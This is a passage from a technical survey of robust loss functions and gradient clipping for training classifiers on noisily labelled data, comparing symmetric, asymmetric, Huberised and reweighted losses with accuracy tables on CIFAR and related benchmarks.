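At p = 0 the weight is 1 − q, whereas under generalised cross-entropy it is zero. The nonzero weight helps an untrained network learn when there are many classes, but it also means that a mislabelled example keeps affecting training even when the network gives its label a probability near zero. If q is 1/2 or less, the weight has no peak between p = 0 and p = 1 and is largest for the hardest examples, as under cross-entropy.

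On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues used symmetric cross-entropy in the form 0.1 times cross-entropy plus 4(1 − p), which makes q about 0.98. The mislabelled examples in the snapshot receive 49% of the weight under this loss, compared with 62% under generalised cross-entropy. Yet symmetric cross-entropy had lower accuracy at 60% symmetric noise (66.1% against 72.0%). A plausible explanation is its floor, which is about a tenth of its peak weight, whereas the weight under generalised cross-entropy at p = 0.0001 is only 0.5% of its peak. The snapshot does not show this difference because its wrong labels are at p = 0.05.

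On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, symmetric cross-entropy reached only 40.0%, slightly less than cross-entropy at 41.4%, while generalised cross-entropy reached 58.9%.

### Normalised cross-entropy

Ma and colleagues found a way to make any positive loss exactly symmetric: divide the loss for the attached label by the sum of the losses for all labels. The K normalised values then always add up to 1. For cross-entropy this gives

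−log p / (−log p_1 − log p_2 − ... − log p_K).

The denominator involves every class, so the loss depends on more than p. Suppose p = 0.5 with ten classes. If the other nine share the rest evenly, the loss is 0.026. If one of them has 0.49 and the other eight share 0.01, the loss is 0.013. The network can therefore halve its loss without raising the probability of the label.

Ma and colleagues explain that normalised cross-entropy underfits because its denominator can grow while p stays fixed. As the example shows, the denominator is smallest when the remaining probability is spread evenly. They state that it is largest then, but their main point still holds. Ou and Zhang describe this relationship correctly. They rewrite the gradient as a weighted cross-entropy gradient plus a term that makes predictions less even. Their upper bound on the gradient's size is highest at the start of training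 and falls much faster than the weight under cross-entropy.

The gradient is also small in absolute terms. With a hundred equal probabilities, the denominator is 100 log 100, or about 460, so the first gradient is about 460 times smaller than under cross-entropy. A larger learning rate could in principle compensate, but when Ma and colleagues multiplied the loss by various constants on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, accuracy improved only slightly, and only late in training.

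### Active and passive losses

The remedy Ma and colleagues proposed is to add absolute error, or its multiple, reverse cross-entropy. A sum of symmetric losses is still symmetric, so the theorem continues to apply. On clean CIFAR-100, Ou and Zhang obtained these accuracies in per cent:

| Loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.97 | 71.02 |
| Absolute error | 10.32 | 9.85 |
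| Normalised cross-entropy | 31.64 | 29.67 |
| Normalised cross-entropy + absolute error | 92.30 | 68.28 |

Two losses that each fail on this dataset nearly match cross-entropy when combined. To explain this, Ma and colleagues write each loss as a sum of one term per class and divide losses into two types. An active loss has a nonzero term only for the labelled class, so it explicitly raises only that class's probability. A passive loss also has nonzero terms for other classes, whose probabilities it explicitly lowers. In their account, the passive part stops the denominator from growing while p stays fixed.

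Ou and Zhang object that whether a loss counts as active or passive depends on how one writes it. Absolute error is passive when written as a sum over all classes of the distance between prediction and label, but that sum always equals 2(1 − p), a single term for the labelled class, which makes the loss active. Both forms have the same values and gradients, so calling the loss passive cannot explain how a network trains.

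Ma and colleagues showed that active-passive pairs beat other pairs, but the other pairs they tested were unlikely to overcome the weaknesses of their component losses. Their passive-passive pair was absolute error plus reverse cross-entropy, which is just a larger multiple of absolute error. Their active-active pair combined normalised cross-entropy with normalised focal loss, and these two losses start from nearly the same formula.

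Ou and Zhang's explanation is that normalised cross-entropy has its largest gradients at the start of training, when absolute error has almost none. As p rises, the gradients of absolute error grow and become larger than those of normalised cross-entropy. This fits the accuracies above and doesn't depend on the distinction between active and passive terms.

The mixture needs tuning for each dataset. With reverse cross-entropy as the second term, Ma and colleagues weighted the two terms equally on CIFAR-10 but used coefficients of 10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. The larger first coefficient makes sense if the main difficulty with a hundred classes is getting training started.

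### Asymmetric losses

A second line of work relaxes the symmetry condition. Under the definition Hu and Ma use, a loss is asymmetric if, for any input with a single most common label, the expected loss is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1. The term again describes the loss, not the noise. Generalised cross-entropy is not asymmetric, because its expected loss for the cats is lowest at a probability of 0.998 or less.

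For a loss of the form f(p), let v be the steepest slope of f divided by its shallowest, which *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* calls the variation ratio. A condition that Hu and Ma prove implies that minimising the loss is certain to select the most common label if that label is at least v times as common as any other. The ratio is 1 for absolute error, e (about 2.7) for the exponential loss e^(−p), and infinite for cross-entropy.

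With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the correct label is 13.5 times as common as each wrong one, so the exponential loss easily satisfies the rule. At 80% noise the ratio is only 2.25, and if 40% of cats are labelled "dog" it is 1.5, so the rule gives no guarantee for the exponential loss in either case.

The same number, v, also limits how fast a model can learn with this loss. If we scale f so that its shallowest slope matches that of absolute error, W(p) is never more than v times p(1 − p). A loss therefore needs v of at least 4 to give examples at p = 0.01 four times the weight that absolute error gives them, and raising v narrows the range of noise the rule covers.

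Ou and Zhang's results on clean CIFAR-100 reflect this limit. They tested two asymmetric losses whose weights are p(1 − p) multiplied by an adjustable factor that stays finite at p = 0. After tuning, training accuracy reached 88% with one loss and 67% with the other. With worse settings, it was 9% and 4%.

### Designs that use the whole prediction

Fast starts and robustness strictly conflict only for losses that depend on p alone. Most newer losses, like normalised cross-entropy, also use the probabilities of the other classes.

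Two papers replace the absolute-error part of the active-passive mixture. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Active Negative Loss*, point out that every passive loss in the original framework is a multiple of absolute error and therefore trains slowly. They instead take the loss for each class other than the label, subtract it from a constant so that a high probability for that class is penalised, and normalise the result. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, use an asymmetric version of the squared error.

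Lemire Paquin and colleagues make a loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all K labels, instead of by division. This works for any loss, and the result is the only symmetric part the loss contains, up to constants. The method turns cross-entropy into the unhinged loss, and generalised cross-entropy into a family that runs from the unhinged loss to absolute error. They describe the two ends of this family as different strategies, with absolute error reducing the influence of misclassified examples and the unhinged loss maintaining the influence of examples the network already classifies correctly.

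*Minimax generalised cross-entropy* also follows the second strategy. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* that the ordinary blend underfits because combining it with the softmax makes the loss non-convex in the logits. They replace the softmax with another way of converting logits to probabilities, which depends on q and makes the loss convex. This conversion has no closed form, so the method finds a normalising constant for each example by repeatedly halving an interval.

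The resulting gradient at logit j is r_j − 1[j = label], where r_j is proportional to p_j^(1−q). This is the cross-entropy gradient with the prediction flattened. With a hundred equally probable classes, the starting weight is 0.99, the same as under cross-entropy. Later, the flattening keeps correctly labelled examples from losing their weight. For example, with ten classes, q = 0.71 and the snapshot's probabilities, suppose each mislabelled example has 0.9 on its true class and the remaining probability is spread evenly. The weights are then 0.87 for mislabelled examples and 0.67 for correctly labelled ones, so the forty mislabelled examples receive 46% of the total.

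Bondugula and colleagues compared the minimax and ordinary versions of the blend over five runs, choosing q for each by validation. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, the minimax version scored 52.7%, the ordinary blend 51.4% and cross-entropy 42.3%. On CIFAR-10 the two versions scored about the same (83.5% and 83.8%), and on Fashion-MNIST the ordinary blend scored one point higher (89.7% to 88.7%). The minimax version learned faster at a fixed q, but tuning q for each version removed most of its advantage in accuracy.

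Their baseline, an earlier convex version of absolute error, reached 62.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 with gradient descent and momentum. Ordinary absolute error stayed below 17% with gradient descent in other groups' experiments, and Zhang and Sabuncu reached at most 38.3% with Adam. The setups differ, but the gap fits the explanation that absolute error underfits because of its small starting weight under the softmax.

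### Losses from univariate base functions

Hu and Ma build multi-class losses from functions of a single variable in two ways. The first, target separation, takes the base loss for the attached label and subtracts a multiple of the sum of the base losses for the other classes. When the multiple is 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes, this is the symmetrisation of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, apart from a constant factor.

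The second construction, binary reduction, compares the label t with one other class i at a time. It computes p_t/(p_t + p_i), applies a two-class loss to that number, and averages over all K − 1 comparisons. Hu and Ma use it because they hypothesise that when a network memorises a wrong label, the probabilities of unrelated classes rise too, and that the comparisons resist this rise.

The weights at the start of training may also help explain why the blend works. In an untrained network every comparison gives 1/2, however many classes there are, so the first gradient does not shrink as classes are added. Under target separation with the paper's choice of base functions, the first gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-100N, the version of CIFAR-100 with human label errors, target separation alone did poorly throughout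 training, while mixtures of the two did much better.

When a loss is built from two-class comparisons between the label and each other class, the total pull on the label no longer describes the loss well, because it doesn't show which comparisons the pull comes from. Suppose a picture of a cat is mislabelled "horse", and the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.05, "cat" 0.9, and eight other classes an even split of the remaining 0.05. If the two-class loss has a constant slope, 94% of the pull on "horse" comes from comparisons with the eight irrelevant classes and only 6% from the comparison with "cat".

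Hu and Ma tested most of these losses in one setup, which makes theirs the most useful comparison. The table gives test accuracies in per cent over three runs. BEF and BQF are their mixtures of the two constructions, with exponential and quadratic base functions respectively.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric |
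|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.1 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 40.0 | 7.8 | 41.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 82.3 | 72.8 | 64.6 | 57.5 | 20.8 | 41.9 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 79.4 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 38.8 | 7.9 | 41.6 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 69.5 | 65.4 | 29.5 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 20.5 |
| Normalised + reverse cross-entropy | 85.9 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 58.1 | 25.6 | 42.1 |
| Active negative loss | 87.0 | 77.9 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 28.3 | 45.5 |
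| Joint asymmetric loss | 87.1 | 79.7 | 70.7 | 64.4 | 22.9 | 56.7 |
| BEF | 87.5 | 80.7 | 71.9 | 64.6 | 32.8 | 59.2 |
| BQF | 87.6 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 29.8 | 60.3 |

Under 40% symmetric noise, the accuracies of the last three losses are too close to separate. The clearest progress since generalised cross-entropy is on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, where accuracy rose from 42% to about 60%. BEF and BQF also match cross-entropy on clean labels, which generalised cross-entropy did not do in these results.

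The ranking changes on labels collected from the web. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, generalised cross-entropy scored 69.9%, ahead of the active-passive mixture (69.2%) and the joint asymmetric loss (67.8%) but behind BEF (72.2%). On Clothing1M, where the networks were pretrained, cross-entropy scored 68.0%, generalised cross-entropy 69.1% and BEF 70.0%. Hu and Ma do not report variation between runs for these two datasets, so differences of a percentage point or less may not be meaningful.

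## Gradient clipping: why a cap on the gradient is not enough

The blends reduce the influence of hard examples by changing the loss formula. Gradient clipping instead keeps cross-entropy and limits how large a gradient can get. The standard method computes the average gradient g of a small batch. If the length of g exceeds a threshold τ, clipping replaces g with τg/‖g‖, which points in the same direction but has length τ. Practitioners use this mainly to stop gradients from exploding in recurrent networks, which process sequences one element at a time. Privacy researchers clip gradients to limit how much any single record can influence the model.

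*Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proved that clipping does not in general limit the harm from wrong labels, even though it caps the influence of each mislabelled example.

### From a clipped gradient to a Huberised loss

Their analysis covers two classes, a linear model and one example per step. The model gives input x the score θ·x, the label y is 1 or −1, and the margin is m = y(θ·x), so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to θ then has length (1 − p)‖x‖. If every input has the same length R, clipping at τ changes the weight profile from 1 − p to

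W(p) = min(1 − p, c), with c = τ/R.

This is the exact gradient of a different loss, which follows cross-entropy until the weight reaches c and then continues as a straight line in m. Menon and colleagues call it a Huberised loss, after the Huber loss in regression, which replaces squared error with absolute error when the error is large.

The weight under cross-entropy never exceeds 1, so a cap of 1 or more has no effect. In the two-group snapshot, a cap of 0.5 only reduces the mislabelled examples' share of the total weight from 93% to 87%. A cap of 0.05 gives all hundred examples the same weight, as the unhinged loss does, and the share falls to 40%. But no cap can give a hard example less weight than an easy one.

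### Four points that defeat a convex loss

The Huberised loss is still convex in the margin, so it is subject to a theorem that Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. They proved it for boosting, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote. The theorem covers any loss φ(m) that is convex, never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at m = 0, and approaches zero as m grows. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and 1/2, they construct four points that a linear classifier can separate perfectly when the labels are clean. With symmetric noise at that rate, the linear classifier that minimises the expected loss gets two of the four wrong, which is no better than guessing.

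All four points have a positive true label, and the boundary must pass through the origin:

- one "large margin" point at (1, 0);
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ);
- two "penalizers", both at (γ, −γ).

Here γ is a number below 1/6 that depends on the loss and the noise rate. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets every point right. But it classifies the three points near the origin with high confidence only if its first coefficient is large, which makes the loss very high whenever noise flips the label of the large-margin point. Raising the second coefficient adds less loss and increases the puller's margin five times as fast as it reduces each penalizer's, so the classifier that minimises the loss misclassifies the penalizers.

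With γ = 1/24 and 20% noise, the expected cross-entropy is lowest at coefficients of about 1.60 and 3.15, which gives the penalizers a margin of −0.06. Capping the weight at 0.27 makes the result slightly worse, because the best coefficients are then about 3.0 and 7.8 and the penalizers' margin is −0.20.

Long and Servedio proved that stopping early does not help either. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists some of the losses that the theorem covers, including those of the boosting methods AdaBoost (exponential), LogitBoost (logistic, which is two-class cross-entropy) and MadaBoost. MadaBoost's loss is exponential for correctly classified points and linear for misclassified ones, so it is AdaBoost's loss with the gradient clipped.

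Flattening the loss helps somewhat. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) points out that LogitBoost is much more robust than AdaBoost, and that its loss grows only about linearly for badly misclassified points. Long and Servedio compared three boosting methods on 100 datasets with 10% of the labels flipped, where a simple majority vote over 21 features would have classified every example correctly. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

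### Clipping only the derivative with respect to p

The logit gradient of cross-entropy is the product of 1/p, from the loss, and p(1 − p), from the softmax. Ordinary clipping caps the product. Menon and colleagues proposed capping only the first factor, 1/p, at a threshold t above 1. This gives the partially Huberised loss:

- f(p) = 1 + log t − tp when p is at most 1/t;
- f(p) = −log p when p is above 1/t.

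Its weight profile is

- W(p) = tp(1 − p) when p is at most 1/t;
- W(p) = 1 − p when p is above 1/t.

When p is below 1/t, the weight is t times the weight under absolute error, so it falls to zero as p does. When p is above 1/t, the weight is the same as under cross-entropy. For t of 2 or more, the weight is largest at p = 1/t. Setting t = 1 gives absolute error everywhere, and a very large t gives cross-entropy. Menon and colleagues swap these two limits when they describe their experiments.

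With t = 2, each mislabelled example in the snapshot has a weight of 0.095 and each correctly labelled one has 0.05. The totals are 3.8 and 3, so the forty mislabelled examples receive 56% of the weight. With t = 10, the totals are 19 and 3, and their share is 86%. If the network lowered p for the wrong labels to 0.01, their share would fall to 21% with t = 2 and 57% with t = 10.

A low threshold also weakens the start of training when there are many classes:

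| Loss | Starting weight, 10 classes | Starting weight, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Partially Huberised, t = 2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Partially Huberised, t = 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Partially Huberised, t = 50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Unlike truncated generalised cross-entropy, which ignores examples below its threshold, this loss can still learn from them, so it needs no warm-up.

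The loss is not symmetric. Menon and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee that, under symmetric noise, the best classifier for clean data has a noisy risk within some constant of the lowest possible noisy risk. That constant can be zero only for a linear loss.

The variation ratio of this loss is t, so the most common label is certain to win if it is at least t times as common as any other. With 40% symmetric noise, "cat" is 13.5 times as common as each wrong label, so the opposing pulls never cancel at t = 2 or t = 10. With 60% noise, "cat" is only 6 times as common. The pulls still never cancel at t = 2, but at t = 10 they cancel when the probability of "cat" is 0.6.

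### The experiments and their replication

Menon and colleagues first tested the losses on data based on Long and Servedio's construction. They replaced the points with narrow clusters, added mirror-image negative examples, drew 1,000 samples and flipped 45% of the labels. Over 500 trials, linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss or its Huberised version performed poorly, while those trained with the partially Huberised loss often separated the classes almost perfectly.

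Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, reimplemented the experiments and learned from the original team that the original paper had misprinted the thresholds. The printed cap of 1 would have left the logistic loss unchanged. The experiments had used a cap of about 0.27, with t at about 1.37. With these values, the reimplementation matched the original results exactly at 20% noise but not at 45%. At 20% noise, the logistic and Huberised losses did no better than chance, and the partially Huberised loss always classified perfectly.

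The variation ratio may explain this difference. At 20% noise, the correct label is four times as common as the wrong one, well above t. At 45% it is only 1.22 times as common, so the loss has no guarantee. Random variation in a sample of 1,000 also matters more.

Both groups also trained image classifiers under symmetric noise. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the original result before the slash and the replication after it. "Clipped" means ordinary clipping of the batch gradient at a length of 0.1.

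| Dataset and loss | No noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 92.4 / 95.8 | 61.4 / 67.8 | 40.6 / 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clipped cross-entropy | 88.3 / 89.3 | 56.7 / 78.7 | 44.2 / 67.6 |
| CIFAR-10, absolute error | 91.3 / 94.1 | 83.8 / 86.0 | 69.3 / 58.6 |
| CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy | 91.7 / 95.3 | 80.8 / 82.4 | 60.0 / 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, partially Huberised, t = 2 | 91.6 / 94.8 | 83.6 / 87.8 | 72.2 / 73.2 |
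| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 66.6 / 75.4 | 29.9 / 45.8 | 11.4 / 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100, clipped cross-entropy | 28.8 / 23.5 | 14.7 / 16.2 | 9.0 / 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100, generalised cross-entropy | 70.1 / 73.3 | 52.0 / 59.5 | 29.9 / 40.3 |
| CIFAR-100, partially Huberised, t = 10 | 66.2 / 60.6 | 44.4 / 43.1 | 18.5 / 24.3 |
| CIFAR-100, partially Huberised, t = 50 | – / 75.4 | – / 49.1 | – / 26.9 |

The CIFAR-10 result for t = 2 replicated well, but several baselines scored much higher in the replication than in the original. On MNIST at 60% noise, cross-entropy scored 98.0% instead of 91.1%, and absolute error scored 97.6% instead of 9.6%, so the new loss no longer showed any advantage on that dataset. Mizrahi and colleagues had corrected a tenfold misprint in the weight decay, a setting that penalises large parameters, and they suspect that differences in the network explain much of the remaining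 gap on CIFAR.

On CIFAR-100, the partially Huberised loss with t = 10 did worse than cross-entropy at every noise rate in the replication. Mizrahi and colleagues attributed this to the loss being close to absolute error, and the starting weights support that explanation. Raising t to 50 restored accuracy on clean labels but left almost no advantage over cross-entropy at 60% noise (26.9% against 26.7%). At that noise rate the correct label is still 66 times as common as each wrong one, so the expected loss with t = 50 favours the correct label. As with the symmetric-loss theorem, this does not prevent the network from memorising wrong labels.

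### Limits for deep networks and mini-batches

The harm in Long and Servedio's construction is also different from memorisation. A linear classifier with two coefficients cannot memorise individual labels. It fails because the wrong labels tilt its one boundary, forcing a choice between a few errors with high loss and many with low loss. Long and Servedio explain that a model free to choose any score for each point could avoid this by keeping its confidence equally low everywhere. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, go further and argue that the linear model causes the failure, not the loss. Menon and colleagues also expected wrong labels to harm deep networks less than they harm the model in Menon and colleagues' worst case.

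The equivalence between clipping and a Huberised loss holds only for single examples. With a mini-batch, clipping multiplies every example's gradient by the same factor, so mislabelled examples keep the same share of the weight within the batch. Yet in the replication, batch clipping raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise from 44.0% to 67.6%. This is probably because the tight cap shortened the steps so much that the network had less time to memorise, much like early stopping. Accuracy on clean labels fell from 95.8% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.4% to 23.5% on CIFAR-100, which fits this explanation.

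Clipping each example's gradient separately changes the examples' relative weights, but in a deep network the length of each gradient also depends on the Jacobian. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compared convolutional networks with and without batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using batch averages. After training, the gradients of mislabelled examples were much more clearly distinct from those of clean examples in the networks with batch normalisation. How selectively a cap affects wrong labels therefore depends on the architecture.

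*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) tested per-example clipping while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify pairs of sentences. With ordinary gradients and the original labels, per-example clipping made little difference to accuracy, which was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for batch clipping and 87.8% for no clipping.

Clipping helped more in zeroth-order training, which avoids backpropagation. This method shifts all the parameters slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and records how each example's loss changes. Capping that change at c multiplies an example's gradient, on average, by

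2Φ(c/G) − 1,

where G is the gradient's length and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a very small c, every example pulls about equally hard. With 30% of the labels randomised, clipping raised accuracy from 68.1% to 73.7%, and mislabelled examples hit the cap more often than clean ones. The advantage disappeared when the noise reached 50%.

Equal weighting may not explain the whole gain. When Gollapudi and colleagues weighted examples equally using ordinary gradients on the original labels, accuracy was at most 87.4%, compared with 87.0% for unclipped training at one of the learning rates they tried. In zeroth-order training, the cap also limits the random variation in each step, which allows a higher learning rate.

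### Clipping the logits

*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduces LogitClip, which clips the network's output instead of its gradient. If the vector of logits is longer than a set maximum, LogitClip shortens it to that length before the softmax. This preserves the ranking of the classes but prevents extreme probabilities. With ten classes and a maximum length of 2, for example, every probability lies between 0.013 and 0.48, so cross-entropy cannot exceed 4.3. Wei and colleagues proved that a smaller maximum gives a tighter bound on the harm from noise, but found that too small a maximum causes underfitting even on clean data.

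Once the logit vector is clipped, W(p) no longer describes the gradient with respect to the original logits. Making the vector longer does not change the loss, so this gradient has no component along the vector, and the rest of the gradient shrinks as the vector gets longer. A wrong label therefore has less effect on a prediction with large logits.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, where the chance of an error depends on the image, LogitClip raised the accuracy of cross-entropy from 68.36% to 86.60% (the paper's table gives 68.26% and 86.74%). Across cross-entropy and the ten other losses Wei and colleagues tested, accuracy ranged from 53.9% to 87.6% without LogitClip and from 86.7% to 88.1% with it, so the choice of loss made little difference on this task once the logits were clipped.

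The size of this gain is uncertain. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, reran LogitClip on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise and found 61.2% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for plain cross-entropy. But they found a large gain with 50% symmetric noise, from 51.6% to 79.3%. Differences in the training setup or the noise may explain the conflict.

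### Changing the threshold during training

Ye and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold cannot suit the whole of training, because the gradients of clean and mislabelled examples change as the network learns. Their method, Optimized Gradient Clipping, keeps the partially Huberised loss but chooses a new t at every step:

1. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the examples' cross-entropy values, treating the one with the lower mean as clean and the other as mislabelled.
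2. For a candidate t, estimate the average size of the clipped derivative with respect to p in each group, and divide the mislabelled group's average by the clean group's.
3. Search for the t that makes this ratio as small as possible without letting it fall below a preset value above 1.

As the network learns, p falls for mislabelled examples and rises for clean ones, so keeping the ratio at a given value requires a smaller t. Without the lower limit in the third step, the search could reduce t to 1, which would turn the loss into absolute error and make the network underfit.

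The method's ratio uses the derivative with respect to p, which leaves out the softmax factor. In the snapshot with t = 2, both this ratio and the ratio of the weights are 1.9. But if the wrong labels were at p = 0.01, the method's ratio would still be 1.9, while the ratio of the weights would be 0.4. The method can therefore overestimate the weight of the least probable labels.

Ye and colleagues compared several ways of setting t on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

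| Threshold on 1/p | 50% symmetric | 80% symmetric | Asymmetric | Instance-dependent | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 51.6 | 36.0 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| Fixed | 84.6 | 34.2 | 59.0 | 44.2 | 79.8 |
| Lowered in a straight line | 81.0 | 42.0 | 77.9 | 65.7 | 75.6 |
| Lowered gradually towards 1 | 85.0 | 21.3 | 81.3 | 73.1 | 82.2 |
| Optimised at each step | 85.2 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

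The fixed threshold did worse than plain cross-entropy under asymmetric and instance-dependent noise. Gradually lowering the threshold t towards 1, without estimating which labels were wrong, recovered most of the difference in both cases, although it failed at 80% symmetric noise. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from lowering the threshold over time. A high t gives unlearned examples enough weight at the start, and a low t later reduces the weight of labels to which the network still assigns low probability. A fixed loss of the form f(p) has to use the same weighting at both stages.

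On CIFAR-100, optimised clipping raised the accuracy of cross-entropy from 49.6% to 67.6% at 50% symmetric noise, but made no difference under asymmetric noise (45.4% against 45.3%). The partially Huberised loss with a fixed threshold reached only 54.1% at 20% symmetric noise, close to the 54.8% that Mizrahi and colleagues found with t = 10. Ye and colleagues may therefore have compared their method with a fixed threshold that was too low for 100 classes.

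## Redrawing the weight profile directly

Researchers can choose the weights directly, instead of choosing a loss formula that determines them, such as a blend or a clipped loss. Backpropagation needs only the gradient at the logits, so a training program can multiply each example's cross-entropy gradient by W(p)/(1 − p), for any W, without computing a loss.

Several groups have tried to fix the underfitting of mean absolute error by changing the weights it gives examples, but they disagree about the cause. Wang, Hua and colleagues blame the small variance of the weights. Ou and Zhang, like Staats and colleagues, blame the tiny weights at the start of training. Each repair changes both quantities, so its success does not show which diagnosis is right, but some simple calculations and a few of the groups' side experiments do.

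### An exponential profile

Wang, Hua and colleagues call their repair IMAE, for "improved MAE". In the notation used here, its weight profile is

W(p) = ½ exp(T p(1 − p)).

The weight still peaks at p = 1/2, as under absolute error, and T sets how far the peak rises above the weight at p = 0 and p = 1. With T = 8, the weight is 3.7 at the peak and 0.5 at both ends. With T = 0, all examples have the same weight.

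They trained the 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and T = 8. It finished with 81.5% test accuracy, 14.6 points higher than with absolute error. It learned 93.1% of the clean subset, compared with 74.3% with absolute error, and predicted 6.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 8.1%. The repair therefore removed most of the underfitting without adding memorisation.

On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy on clean labels from 8.2% to 69.2%, just below cross-entropy at 70.0%. With 40% noise it reached 54.7%, only 1.5 points above cross-entropy. These results all come from a single random seed, so the 1.5-point gap may not be meaningful.

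### Testing the variance explanation

Wang, Hua and colleagues calculate that their profile with T = 8 raises the variance of the weights from 0.09 to 4.55 if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Most of that increase comes from larger weights overall. Doubling every weight quadruples the variance but leaves the relative influence of any two examples unchanged. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes this effect and gives 45% for absolute error and 48% for the exponential profile, so the relative spread has hardly changed.

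The weight of very hard examples changes much more. At p = 0.01, where a typical example starts when there are a hundred classes, the exponential profile is at about 15% of its peak weight, while absolute error is at about 4% of its own. At p = 0.001 the figures are 14% and 0.4%. The exponential profile was meant to make weights differ more, but it makes them differ less among the hardest examples, and so it also raises the weights examples have at the start of training.

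The experiments with other values of T also count against low variance as the cause of poor fitting. On clean CIFAR-10, the network trained with T = 0.5 fitted 99.8% of its training labels, compared with about 96% under absolute error, although the variance was only 0.002. Networks fitted the clean labels about equally well for every T from 0 to 8 and worst at T = 16. The variance at T = 16 is 354, so low variance cannot explain the poor fit there. A low starting weight can explain it, because with ten classes an example starts near p = 0.1, where it has only 8% of the peak weight at T = 16, compared with 28% at T = 8.

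Wang, Kodirov and colleagues trained a 44-layer network on clean CIFAR-100 with several weightings, including equal weights for all examples. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the weight profiles, assuming the usual q = 0.7 for generalised cross-entropy. The last column gives the test accuracy they measured in a single run with each weighting.

| Weighting | Weight at p = 0.01, as a share of the peak | Standard deviation of the weights, as a share of their mean | Test accuracy (%) |
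|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 4% | 45% | 8.2 |
| Squared loss | 7% | 61% | 28.0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 12% | 42% | 63.6 |
| Equal weights | 100% | 0% | 67.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 99% | 58% | 70.0 |

Accuracy rises with the starting weight, except in the last two rows, where it is nearly tied. It shows no such relation to the spread of the weights. With equal weights, which have no variance, the network learned almost as well as under cross-entropy. When Wang, Kodirov and colleagues multiplied the weights of absolute error by a constant, accuracy was still only 7.5%.

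The starting weight does not fully explain how well a profile performs, however. With ten classes, absolute error starts at 36% of its peak weight and the exponential profile at only 28%, but the exponential profile did far better on noisy CIFAR-10. The main reason is probably not that its weights are larger in absolute terms, which acts like a higher learning rate, because it still beat absolute error by 7 to 37 points with Adam, which partly cancels such differences in scale.

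A more likely reason is that the exponential profile never gives an example less than about 14% of the peak weight. If the network misses a whole class at first, it can still learn that class later, which is difficult under absolute error. If so, the minimum weight at low p matters as much as the weights at the start, though nobody tracked individual classes in these experiments to check this.

Variance may still matter for wrong labels. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, networks trained with T = 8 or 16 ended with much higher test accuracy than those with smaller T. A larger T lowers the weight of very hard examples relative to moderately hard ones, which protects against memorisation.

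### Choosing the peak and the spread

*Derivative Manipulation*, the later paper by Wang, Kodirov and colleagues, generalises the exponential profile to

W(p) = ½ exp(β p^λ (1 − p)).

The peak is at p = λ/(λ + 1), and β controls how sharply the weights rise towards it. Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier profile. Setting λ = 0 puts the peak at p = 0, as under cross-entropy, and setting β = 0 gives every example equal weight.

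The researchers tested which examples should get the most weight at each noise rate. The table shows final test accuracy in per cent for the 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. For each peak, they tried four values of β and reported the best result.

| Peak of the profile | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (p = 0) | 76.8 | 60.9 | 37.2 | 16.1 |
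| None (equal weights) | 58.1 | 44.9 | 57.9 | 28.2 |
| p = 0 | 76.4 | 65.6 | 53.9 | 21.3 |
| p = 1/3 | 87.8 | 79.9 | 58.5 | 22.4 |
| p = 1/2 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 31.5 |
| p = 2/3 | 85.5 | 52.7 | 72.5 | 32.8 |

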